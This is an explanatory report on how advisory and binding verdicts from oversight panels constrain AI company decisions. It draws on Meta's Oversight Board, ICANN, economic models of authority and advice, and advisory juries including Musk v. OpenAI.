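# Advisory and Binding Verdicts in the Oversight of AI

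## What makes a panel's verdict advisory or binding

Courts, government agencies and companies often ask a group of people to judge a question before someone acts on it. A jury hears evidence for a judge, a committee of scientists reviews a drug for a regulator, and a safety team at an AI company studies a new model before release. The group's verdict is advisory if the person who asked for it may do the opposite, and binding if that person must carry it out. AI companies have set up safety committees, trustees and outside reviewers to check decisions that their executives would otherwise make alone, but the names of these bodies ("board", "council", "oversight committee") seldom show whether their verdicts are binding.

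### Terms

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has to decide whether to release a new model, and six safety researchers study it first. The researchers are a panel, a group that judges a question someone else would otherwise decide alone. The chief executive is the decision-maker, the person or body whose act the verdict concerns. The researchers conclude that the model is not ready. Their verdict is advisory if the chief executive may lawfully release the model anyway, and binding if the company's charter obliges her to hold the release unless the board of directors reverses the verdict.

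An override is acting against a panel's verdict, such as releasing a model after the panel has said no. A bypass is avoiding a verdict by not asking the panel, not informing it, or acting before it answers, such as releasing the model on Friday because the panel reports on Monday. A veto is the power to stop a proposed act but not to order a different one. With a veto, the panel could block the release but could not make the company ship a smaller model instead.

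An outsider who can see both a panel's verdicts and the final decisions can count the overrides, but a bypass may leave no verdict to compare with the decision. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recounts that Axon, which makes tasers and police body cameras, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, so the board had given no verdict on the plans. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned.

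An authority can be required to consult a body without being required to follow its opinion. Under French administrative law, an authority must seek an opinion on some questions but may then disregard it (an *avis simple*), while on others it may act only in line with the opinion (an *avis conforme*).

### The steps of a verdict

Any oversight verdict passes through six steps, and the rules for each step help determine how much effect the verdict can have. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful example because its rules are public and unusually detailed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the board through a trust, and the board reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts.

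Before a panel can give a verdict, someone has to refer the question to it. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), users who have exhausted Meta's appeals have fifteen days to bring a case, and Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of the board then chooses which cases to hear. The board cannot hear cases about some content, such as content on WhatsApp and Messenger.

Even where the board's verdict is binding, Meta keeps some control over the information the board sees. Meta must supply the post, its history and the policy reasoning behind the company's decision. The board may ask for more, but Meta may decline if it determines that the information is not reasonably required, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds.

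The rules also fix which decisions the panel can make. In a standard case, five board members can leave the post up, leave it up behind a warning screen, or remove it. They may attach policy recommendations to their decision. The short list of options is practical because anyone can check whether a post is still there.

Meta then has seven days to carry out the decision on the post. It must also look for identical content in a parallel context, but it has to act on those copies only if it determines that it has the technical and operational capacity.

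Whether a verdict is binding also depends on who can reverse it. Before Meta's Oversight Board publishes a decision, a majority of the full board can send the draft to a new panel. After publication, nobody at Meta can reverse the decision, but it does not bind the company if carrying it out could break the law.

Finally, the rules determine who learns of the verdict. The board publishes its decisions, and Meta must publicly state what it did in response. Where a panel reports only in private, outsiders cannot know when the decision-maker has rejected its verdict.

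### Five degrees of force

Panel verdicts range from advice that nobody has to read to decisions that nobody can undo. The scale below sorts them by what a decision-maker needs in order to go against them.

| Kind of verdict | What going against it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Advice the decision-maker may ignore in silence | Nothing |
| 2. Advice the decision-maker must answer | A reply, usually public and with reasons |
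| 3. Advice with a legal presumption in its favour | Clearing a set bar, such as a supermajority or a finding of clear error |
| 4. A veto that a higher body can lift | The higher body's consent |
| 5. A final decision | No ordinary route |

The first three kinds are advisory because a decision-maker that clears the bar can depart from the advice on its own authority, however high the bar is. A liftable veto is the first binding kind, because the decision-maker has to persuade someone else to lift it.

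Much advice requires no response by default. Some company AI committees offer guidance but cannot block or delay a project, according to TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*, and nothing in such an arrangement obliges executives to explain their decisions. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024) also provides that federal advisory committees should only advise, but it requires a response when a committee advises the President. Within a year of the committee's public report, the President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Similarly, Meta may reject policy changes recommended by its Oversight Board, but it must respond publicly within sixty days.

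Advice comes closer to binding when it is presumed to stand unless a special majority rejects it. States advise the board of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, through its Governmental Advisory Committee. According to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws*, the board must inform the committee and give reasons when it acts against ordinary advice, but it can reject consensus advice only if at least 60% of the board votes to do so. ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016) defines consensus as general agreement with no formal objection, and requires both sides to try in good faith to find a mutually acceptable solution after a rejection.

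On a board of fifteen, a 60% threshold requires nine votes, only one more than a simple majority. A proposal in CircleID's *Bringing a responsible closure to the gTLD implement process* (2011) would have required more than 66%, or ten votes. The obligation to negotiate may constrain the directors more than the extra vote does.

At Meta's Oversight Board, a case selection committee decides which appeals go forward, but a majority of the full board can override it. A company could include a similar override in its contract with an outside ethics board. Schuett and colleagues suggest a clause that lets the directors override the ethics board only if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did.

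At the far end, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are final in the sense used here. An ordinary civil jury is harder to place. *Title VI. Trials (Rules 38-53)* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2025) reprints the US federal rules, which let a judge set aside the jury's verdict on a party's motion, but only if a reasonable jury would have lacked a legally sufficient basis for it. The judge may also order a new trial. The verdict is still binding because the judge, who also enters the judgment, can undo it only on narrow grounds.

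### Where binding force comes from

Juries get their power from law, but a company's panel needs another source, and the choice of source affects how long the power lasts. According to Schuett and colleagues, a contract can make an external board's decisions binding on a company, although the board cannot physically force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach. They think it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal panel's decisions legally binding. Senior management can also disband an internal panel.

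Companies can still give internal committees the last word. BlackLine, a maker of accounting software, told TechTarget that its AI governance committee has final say on ethical and risk-related issues and can halt a deployment. On the scale above, the committee makes final decisions. But its power rests on the company's own policy, and a company that can rewrite the policy can in effect override the committee. The Oversight Board's bylaws limit this kind of override. Meta may amend the article that contains its commitments to the board, but an amendment that removes an authority it has already granted needs the consent of two-thirds of the board's members. The amendment clause in a panel's charter therefore matters as well as the list of powers.

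### One body, several powers

A single body can issue both binding and advisory verdicts, because the degree of force depends on the question being decided. In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* that Meta had to take down a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor. It also recommended changes to Meta's rules on labelling deepfakes, which Meta could decline. In *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, Constantin (2026) reported on that case and a related one about a Muslim campaigner, and counted nine recommendations. The binding part concerned particular posts, while the advisory part could affect every later deepfake on the platform.

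Courts vary the force of a verdict more deliberately. A federal judge can appoint a master, an outsider who takes on a defined task such as a difficult calculation of damages. The judge decides every objection to the master's factual findings afresh unless the parties agree, with the court's approval, that the judge will correct only clear errors or, for some appointments, that the findings will be final. The master may do the same work under any of these arrangements. Similarly, where the parties have no right to a jury, the judge may use one for advice or, if the parties consent and no statute prevents it, give its verdict full effect.

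### Four families of panel

The evidence on how decision-makers treat verdicts comes mainly from four families of panel.

Advisory juries hear cases that carry no right to a jury, as one did in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, and the judge must still make findings of fact. An appeals court then reviews the judgment "as though no jury had been present", a phrase quoted from an earlier case in *Elsinor Prouty Mallory v. Citizens Utilities Company*.

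Scientific committees are made up of outside experts who assess evidence for a public agency. Some vote on new medicines for the US Food and Drug Administration, for example. The agency makes the decision, and researchers can compare it with the committee's vote because both are on record.

Company safety groups judge the products or plans of the company that set them up. Their members may be employees, directors or outsiders. Their powers vary widely, even within one company. OpenAI, for example, has one group that advises on safety and a separate committee that can stop a release.

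Auditors and outside reviewers examine a company from outside its chain of command and report what they find. Regulators can enforce the findings of some reviewers, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that evaluators of the leading AI laboratories "can look and warn, but not stop".

### Power on paper and power in practice

A panel's place on the scale from advisory to binding describes its formal authority, which is its right to decide under the rules. Real authority is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. A panel can have more or less control than the rules give it.

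Advice can influence a decision even when the recipient is free to reject it. ICANN's directors may lawfully reject even consensus advice from governments, and if negotiation fails they issue a final explanation and proceed, so the governments have no veto. Yet BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* points out that a government that loses inside ICANN can still legislate, regulate and sue, so a director voting on the advice has reason to consider those powers too. Few panels have members with such powers, but Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Criminal Justice*, find that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also has influence without binding authority. They credit its reputation and the agencies' duty to respond to its recommendations.

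Formal power can also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They conclude that a power to stop something is only "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. That is a sensible rule for judging a company's promises, but if a panel has never vetoed anything, it may have been timid, or staff may have dropped the proposals they expected it to block.

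Published documents show only the formal side of a panel's authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies on several criteria, including whether they had a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% on this criterion, and no other company scored above 25%. These scores are useful for comparing commitments, but not for determining whether either committee has ever changed a release.

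Researchers need to know when decision-makers override advice, and what makes advice constrain someone who is free to ignore it. They can partly answer the first question by computing an agreement rate, the share of verdicts that the final decision matched. But a high agreement rate doesn't show that the advice constrained anyone. A judge who agrees with nine advisory juries out of ten may have reached the same view alone in all nine cases, and a committee that wants to stay in favour may recommend only what the chief executive already intends to do. Evidence of constraint has to come from other sources, ideally cases where the decision-maker was leaning the other way before the panel reported.

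## Why a decision-maker follows advice it is free to ignore

A chief executive who was leaning towards releasing a model may hold it back after her safety panel objects. The panel may have convinced her that the model is dangerous, or she may still think it is safe but expect trouble if the public learns that she went against the panel. Economists have modelled both persuasion and pressure, and psychologists have measured how much advice changes the opinions people already hold.

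### An adviser who knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of formal and real authority. In its model, a decision-maker and an adviser face several possible projects without knowing at first which are good. Each works to find out and ends up knowing either everything about the projects or nothing. At least one project is so bad that a decision-maker who has learned nothing would rather choose no project than pick one at random.

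If the decision-maker learns the facts, she chooses her own favourite project and has no need of the adviser. If she learns nothing, she approves whatever an informed adviser proposes, because she expects to gain from his favourite too. He then has real authority without formal authority. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she learns the facts, e is the chance that the adviser does, and B is her profit from her favourite project. The last term, α, measures how far their aims agree. In the simplest version it is the chance that both favour the same project.

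Suppose she learns the facts 20% of the time and α is 70%. Out of 100 proposals, she can judge 20 for herself and rejects 6 of those. She approves the other 94, but 80 of them without knowing the facts. If she instead always learned the facts and α were 94%, an outsider would again see 94 approvals out of 100, although this adviser would have had no influence.

Decision-makers rubber-stamp more when they are overloaded or rushed. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week spent checking a proposal uses up a larger share of the product's useful life, so the decision-maker checks less. This helps an expert committee when its recommendation is the only proposal an official receives. At an AI company, though, the proposal to release a model usually comes from the people who built it, and a rushed chief executive may rubber-stamp their plan instead of a safety panel's objection. *Behavioural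 feasible set* (2026), which discusses AI tools for managers, summarises the theory as saying that real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A safety panel has little of either if it gets its facts from the product team and speaks only after the team has proposed a date.

A decision-maker who often overrides her adviser can also end up with worse advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser puts less effort into learning the facts when he expects her to overrule him, and if their aims are far apart, he may withhold information that would help her check his proposals. She can therefore gain from a reputation for intervening only on important matters. They add that anyone counting overrulings has to correct for the proposals an adviser never makes because he expects a refusal.

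### What an override costs

Sometimes a decision-maker knows enough to disagree with advice and follows it anyway. Aghion and Tirole describe a related case, in which the decision-maker can stop a project that is already under way, but only at a price. She steps in when she has more to gain than the price, and lets smaller disagreements pass. Applied to a panel's advice, the rule is that the decision-maker overrides when

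gain from overriding > cost of giving reasons + (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

A decision-maker follows advice she is free to ignore when she expects to lose more than she gains by overriding it. A persuasive panel reduces the gain she expects, because after hearing it she thinks less of her own plan. Pressure increases the loss, so she may follow the advice even if she still prefers her own plan.

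Suppose a chief executive expects to gain $10 million by releasing a model against the panel's advice. Writing a defensible explanation would cost $1 million in staff and legal time. She estimates a 10% chance that outsiders learn of the override, in which case lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company $50 million. The expected cost of overriding the panel is $1 million + 0.1 × $50 million = $6 million, which is less than the gain, so she releases the model. The table shows the results under different terms, using the same invented figures.

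| Situation | Cost of reasons | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Cost of overriding | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1m | 10% | $50m | $6m | Override |
| More publicity | $1m | 50% | $50m | $26m | Follow |
| More demanding reasons | $3m | 10% | $50m | $8m | Override |
| Heavier sanctions | $1m | 10% | $100m | $11m | Follow |
| Heavier sanctions in full secrecy | $1m | 0% | $100m | $1m | Override |

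Publicity changes the decision-maker's choice once the chance of exposure passes 18%. Sanctions change it once the loss passes $90 million, but they have no effect if nobody will ever find out. The cost of writing reasons would have to pass $5 million to change her choice by itself, and few rules require paperwork that expensive. A duty to give reasons probably has more effect by raising the chance of exposure and the loss, because published reasons disclose the override and weak ones give critics something to attack.

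A fixed expected loss from scandal deters a decision-maker from overriding the panel only when the gain from doing so is smaller. If the release were worth $40 million, the chief executive would go ahead even in the row with more publicity. A panel could therefore have its advice followed on nineteen routine questions and overridden on the twentieth, which mattered most, and its agreement rate would still be 95%. The risk of scandal also deters good overrides as well as bad ones, because a decision-maker who correctly believes that the panel has made a mistake has the same reason to avoid a scandal as one who is just impatient.

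### How much a biased adviser can convey

Advice that carries no pressure matters only if the decision-maker believes it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the facts, wants a somewhat different outcome from the decision-maker, and can send any message without penalty. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture works through a simple version in which the fact unknown to the decision-maker is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

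Let t be the best release date for a model from the chief executive's point of view, where 0 is 1 January and 1 is 31 December. The panel knows t, and she does not. She picks a date y, and her loss is (y − t)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The panel prefers release at t + b, and its loss is (y − t − b)². Both sides know b, the panel's bias. If b is 0.1, the panel wants release about five weeks later than she would if she knew t.

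The panel cannot simply report the date. If the decision-maker took every report at face value, the panel would add five weeks to each date. She would anticipate this, and the reports would lose their meaning.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the panel reports only whether t is "early" or "late", meaning below or above some cut-off c. After "early" her best choice is the middle of the lower interval, c/2. After "late" it is the middle of the upper one, (1 + c)/2. For the panel to report truthfully on both sides of the cut-off, it must be indifferent between the two messages when t is exactly c. Its preferred date, c + b, must then lie halfway between her two choices:

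c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, or about 20 April. She releases at 0.15 (late February) after "early" and at 0.65 (late August) after "late". When the best date is exactly 0.3, the panel prefers 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both release dates, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

Advice can be more detailed only if the panel's aims are closer to the decision-maker's. An equilibrium with k messages exists only if the bias b is less than 1/[2k(k − 1)], which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for three messages. A panel with a bias of 0.1 is therefore limited to two messages. Once the bias reaches ¼, the two-message equilibrium no longer exists either, and no advice is credible.

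If the chief executive knows only that the date t lies in an interval of width w, and picks the middle, her average squared error is w²/12. The date falls in that interval with probability w, so the interval adds w³/12 to her expected loss. For intervals of width 0.3 and 0.7, her expected loss is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031.

Advice can also fail when the adviser's bias is small. A second equilibrium, called babbling, always exists, in which the adviser's message carries no information and the decision-maker ignores it. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that neither side can end this alone. The adviser has no reason to investigate if the decision-maker won't pay attention, and the decision-maker has no reason to pay attention to an adviser who hasn't investigated. The paper finds no such problem when the adviser has the power to decide.

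### Advice compared with a binding verdict

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compared taking advice with handing the decision to the informed adviser. In the release example, handing it over means making the panel's verdict binding. The panel then picks t + b every time, so the chief executive's loss is b². With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.010, about a third of her loss under advice. For any bias small enough to allow two messages, her loss under two-message advice is b² + 1/48, which is 1/48 more than under a binding verdict.

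With a bias of 0.3, the panel's advice conveys nothing. The decision-maker releases at the midpoint of the year, 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. Under a binding verdict, her loss would be 0.3², or 0.090. She does slightly better by keeping the decision, but only because she ignores the panel and decides alone. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289, which is beyond the point where advice stops being credible. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, confirm that in this version of the model a binding verdict is better for the decision-maker whenever advice conveys anything at all.

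The choice is less stark if the binding power has limits. Foerster and Habermacher cite an earlier result that, for any bias b below ½, the decision-maker does best to let the adviser choose anything up to a cap of 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3, the panel could pick any date up to 0.7. When the best date for the company is below 0.4, the panel picks the date it prefers, which adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 to the chief executive's average loss. When the best date is later than that, the panel picks 0.7, which adds 0.018. The total of 0.054 is well below both 0.083 and 0.090. A company that thinks its safety panel is far too cautious could therefore still gain by letting it delay releases up to a fixed limit.

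Dessein's 2002 paper finds that keeping a veto over the adviser's choice usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless their aims are in extreme conflict. A likely reason is that the adviser starts proposing what will avoid a veto instead of what the facts support.

Advice can have the same effect as a binding verdict when a question has only two answers, as many oversight questions do. Sørensen's *Accept or Reject* finds that when a decision-maker with no information of her own must accept or reject a project, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegating the decision. Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A panel would release it below 0.5, and the chief executive would release it below 0.6, with her gain or loss from a release proportional to the distance from her own limit. If the panel says no without giving the figure, she knows only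 that the danger is between 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.75, so she holds the model back. She does this even when the true figure is 0.55, because she cannot distinguish that case from worse ones. She would ignore the panel's "no" only if her own limit were above 0.75. But if the product team could show her that the figure was 0.55, she would override the panel.

### Counting the public's losses

These comparisons count the decision-maker's losses, which is reasonable for a firm choosing how to run a division. A safety panel exists partly to protect people outside the company, so their losses matter too. Suppose the public and the panel both want release at t, and the company wants it 0.1 earlier. The gap between panel and company is still 0.1, so the panel can still send only two messages, "early" or "late", with the cut-off at 0.3. The company takes the middle of that interval and subtracts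 0.1, so it releases at 0.05 or 0.55.

The public loses 0.031 from the vague messages and 0.1², or 0.01, from the company's haste, for a total of about 0.041. If the verdict were binding, the panel would choose t and the public would lose nothing. The second row below shows the same calculations for a gap of 0.3.

| Gap between panel and company | Company's loss with advice | Company's loss with a binding verdict | Public's loss with advice | Public's loss with a binding verdict |
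|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.173 | 0 |

The company should prefer to be bound when the gap is small. When the gap is large, the public has about four times as much to gain from a binding verdict, but the company would rather keep the decision. Companies are therefore least likely to grant unlimited binding power voluntarily in the cases where outsiders most need it.

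This analysis assumes that the panel knows t, which is probably the model's least reliable assumption. A company's staff train and test the AI system, and the panel may see only what they pass on. If a well-meaning panel has binding power but knows nothing about t, it can do no better than choose 0.5, which gives the public an average loss of 0.083. In this example, a biased but fully informed company acting alone would release 0.1 too early, and the public's loss would be only 0.010, about one eighth as much.

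Giving a panel binding power is better for the public than leaving an informed company alone only if the panel's typical error is smaller than the company's bias. For a panel with some information, the break-even point is an average squared error of 0.010, or a typical error of about five weeks. A panel's access to test results can therefore matter as much as its formal powers.

Later theory also qualifies the case for handing over decisions. Foerster and Habermacher cite work by Argenziano and colleagues and by Ivanov in which advice can be better than delegation if the expert is imperfectly informed. An expert's powers can also affect what he learns. In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019), an expert with the power to decide finds out which action suits him best and takes it, while one who has to persuade someone else may gather information that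 is equally useful to both. Aghion and Tirole's model supports delegation, because an adviser whom nobody can overrule works harder to learn the facts. An expert's focus on what suits him is a concern mainly when the panel's aims differ from the public's, and the extra effort helps the public if the panel shares its aims.

### How far people discount advice

The decision-makers in these models give advice exactly the weight it deserves, but experiments suggest that real ones usually give it less. In the usual design, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes, a participant called the judge makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the weight she gave the advice by how far she moved towards it. If she first guesses that an orange has 60 calories, hears 100, and settles on 72,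 she has moved 12 of the 40 calories towards the advice, giving it a weight of 30%.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, used the term egocentric discounting for people's tendency to favour their own opinion over an adviser's. *Seeking advice*, a review of later work, calls this the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. It adds that averaging one's own estimate with the adviser's is usually the most successful strategy, but that people combine the two only some of the time. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinions but not those behind the adviser's.

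Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more, and that participants gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. A chief executive who knows her product well may give an oversight panel the least weight when it disagrees with her most. Some of that discounting could be reasonable, because an estimate far from a well-informed person's own is more likely to be a mistake, but those disagreements are also where a panel is most useful.

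Adding members may not help much either. Yaniv (2012) reports that people gave other opinions about the same total weight whether they received two, four or eight. If that total were 30%, each of eight advisers would get less than 4%, whereas a simple average that included the decision-maker's own opinion would give the eight advisers 89% between them.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to oversight. The experiments mostly concern estimates by individuals who don't answer to the public or a court, and an oversight panel that has studied a question for weeks can explain its reasoning. If people discount advice because they cannot see the adviser's reasons, a written report should influence them more than a bare number or a vote. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would have earned more by taking more advice, but argues that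 discounting it may be sensible outside the laboratory, where too much trust can be dangerous. Sobel and Crawford's model supports this point for biased advisers, since the chief executive in the release example would be wrong to take the panel's dates at face value.

### Voting when the vote only advises

Panels usually reach verdicts by voting, and members may vote differently when the vote is only advisory. A member who cares about the outcome should consider when her vote could change it. Under a binding majority rule, this happens only when the other members are evenly split. In an advisory vote, it happens when her vote would change the decision-maker's choice, which may be at a quite different count.

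Suppose a panel of three is judging whether a model is dangerous, and danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. Each member privately examines different evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each wants to block the release if danger is more likely than not. If the majority vote is binding, each member does best to vote as her evidence suggests, provided the others do too. Her vote changes the outcome only when the other two disagree, and in that case their evidence cancels out, so her own is the best guide.

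The vote could instead be advisory, with a chief executive who will hold the model back only if she is more than 80% sure that it is dangerous. If everyone votes honestly, two objections out of three imply a 70% chance of danger and three imply about 93%, so she will act only on a unanimous objection. A member whose own evidence looks reassuring can work out that his vote matters only if both colleagues object. In that case two pieces of evidence point to danger and one to safety, so the chance of danger is 70%, which is enough for him to want the release blocked. He therefore votes to object, against his own evidence.

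Her colleagues can reason in the same way, so the three members will not all vote honestly. If members object whatever they have seen, their objections carry no information, and the chief executive has good reason to ignore even a unanimous panel. The problem arises because the chief executive must be surer of danger than the members before she stops a release. If she held the model back whenever danger was more likely than not, as they would, she would act on two objections and the members could vote honestly.

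The effect depends on members anticipating how the decision-maker will interpret the tally. Scientists on a real committee may just answer the question put to them, out of professional habit or because their names are attached to their votes. The discussion before the vote can also bring out evidence that the vote count would not show. Dessein (2007), in *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, models a committee that develops proposals and debates them openly before either a leader or a majority vote decides. A chief executive who hears such a debate may learn that two members saw signs of danger and one did not, which is more than she could safely infer from three votes to object.

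## Advisory juries and the judges who may depart from them

A judge hears the same witnesses and sees the same exhibits as an advisory jury. In the economic models, an adviser influences a decision-maker mainly by knowing something she doesn't, and jurors have no such advantage over the judge. Nine people may notice things that one person misses, but a judge who regularly defers to juries probably has other reasons too. Courts in the United States and South Korea have used advisory juries under several sets of rules, and their records give some idea of how often judges depart from a verdict and in which direction.

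### How a federal advisory jury works

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in federal civil suits of the kind that English common-law courts once heard, chiefly claims for money damages. The right does not cover claims of the kind that went to the separate courts of equity, such as disputes over trusts. For those claims, Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge try any issue with an advisory jury, at a party's request or on her own initiative.

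Many lawsuits mix legal and equitable claims, which limits the judge's freedom. In *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* (1959), the Supreme Court held that when both kinds of claim depend on the same facts, a jury must normally decide those facts first. The judge must then accept the jury's findings when she rules on the equitable claims, so she cannot avoid a binding verdict by ruling on those claims first.

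An advisory jury trial looks like any other jury trial until the verdict. The lawyers question witnesses, the judge explains the law, and the jurors fill in a verdict form. Rule 52 then requires the judge to find the facts herself and to state her conclusions of law separately, aloud in court or in a written opinion. She must do this whether or not she agrees with the jury, so overriding the jury takes little extra work.

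On appeal, the higher court ignores the verdict. It decides questions of law afresh, but it sets aside the judge's findings of fact only for clear error, which means it must be firmly convinced that she made a mistake. The losing side therefore gains nothing by showing that she departed from the verdict. A mistake in her instructions to the jury usually matters less than in an ordinary jury trial, because she can still apply the right law in her own findings. But if she simply adopted the verdict, the losing side can argue that she adopted the mistake with it.

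### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by building a for-profit business out of the charity, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

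*Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, provided for nine jurors and no alternates, and assigned the jury the question of whether Musk had sued OpenAI in time. Days before the trial, the judge divided it into liability and remedies phases. According to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, she also limited the jury to an advisory role and reserved key financial issues for the court.

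She kept control of the questions and the evidence as well. Her verdict form had eight questions, and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted before the jury retired that the first ones, on the time limit, could end its work early. Musk's claims could survive only if he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021. He said he realised what had happened only in late 2022, when Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI came to light. The judge also stopped the AI researcher Stuart Russell from telling jurors that advanced AI might cause human extinction, because she thought it would be prejudicial. When jurors raised questions about AI safety, she refused to let the lawyers respond.

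The jury of six women and three men had heard eleven days of live testimony from more than twenty witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. It began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. At 10:23, a court official interrupted the judge's hearing on remedies with a note that the jury had reached a verdict. The jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They never got to whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it, so the short deliberation doesn't show that they treated the wider case lightly.

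Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she told the parties a brief written ruling would follow.

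Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims, and federal rules normally don't allow an appeal until a court has decided the whole case. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, therefore expected to ask the judge to let an appeal go ahead early. Fortune reported that she suggested an appeal might be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact.

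The appeal may have to address how Gonzalez Rogers described her decision. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", which resembles the reasonable-jury test for upholding a binding verdict. Rule 52 goes further and requires the judge to decide which account she herself finds more probable, and a judge can think a verdict reasonable while believing the opposite. She also said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, which suggests she did agree with the jury.

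### What a promise does to advice

The judge had told the parties before the verdict that she expected to follow it. When she accepted the jury's findings as the court's own, she said she was confirming a "prior indication", according to a CNN report relayed by Public TV (2026). The verdict was still advisory, because a court's informal indication does not replace the consent that Rule 39(c) requires for a binding one. But the indication made an override harder, because she would have had to go back on her word in front of the world's press as well as disagree with nine jurors.

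A promise of this kind gives the panel more authority in practice without changing its formal authority. Lawyers who believe the promise will aim their arguments at the jurors, since persuading the judge alone may not help. The promise may also affect how seriously jurors take their task, if they know about it. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Supreme Court overturned a death sentence because a prosecutor had told jurors that a higher court would review their decision. The justices feared that jurors who thought the responsibility lay with another court would choose death too readily.

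But a promise to follow the jury makes agreement much harder to interpret. Suppose a judge sitting alone would reach the same conclusion as her jury in 80 cases out of 100. If she promises to follow every verdict and does, the agreement rate is 100%, but the juries have changed the result in only 20 cases. Gonzalez Rogers's remark about dismissing the case on the spot is evidence that her jury did not change the result, although she made the remark after hearing the verdict.

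A federal judge also cannot safely promise to adopt whatever the jury finds, because she must make her own findings. A promise to accept any verdict that the evidence reasonably supports is easier to defend, and it would fit her remark about substantial evidence. In effect, it creates a presumption in favour of the jury's verdict, though that presumption rests on the judge's word.

In a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), Musk called the judge an activist who "simply used the jury as a fig leaf". A jury that agrees with the judge does make her decision easier to defend in public. Shari Diamond, a law professor who studies juries, told Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury supports the legitimacy of the outcome, even though an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with the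 higher court. But the judge could have decided the trust claims alone. By seating a jury and indicating that she would follow it, she risked a verdict she disagreed with. The accusation would be stronger if she had kept her intentions to herself until she saw whether the verdict helped her.

A chief executive could make the same promise about a safety panel. The promise would constrain her most if she made it publicly before the panel reported and the panel's verdict were also public. If she announces only after the verdict that she had always meant to follow the panel, she has not risked having to follow a verdict she dislikes.

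### Citizen juries in South Korea

South Korea has used advisory juries in criminal trials since January 2008. Its constitution guarantees a trial by qualified judges, and lawmakers worried that a binding jury would violate that guarantee. So they created citizen participation trials, in which jurors give a verdict on guilt and opinions on the sentence, but professional judges decide both. A case is tried this way only if the defendant chooses it, and the court can refuse.

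The jury has nine members if the charge can carry death or life imprisonment, and usually seven otherwise. Five are enough if the defendant admits the main facts. The jurors first deliberate without the judges and try to reach a unanimous verdict. If they cannot, they must hear the judges' opinions before deciding their advisory verdict by majority vote. A unanimous jury may also hear those opinions if a majority of its members asks.

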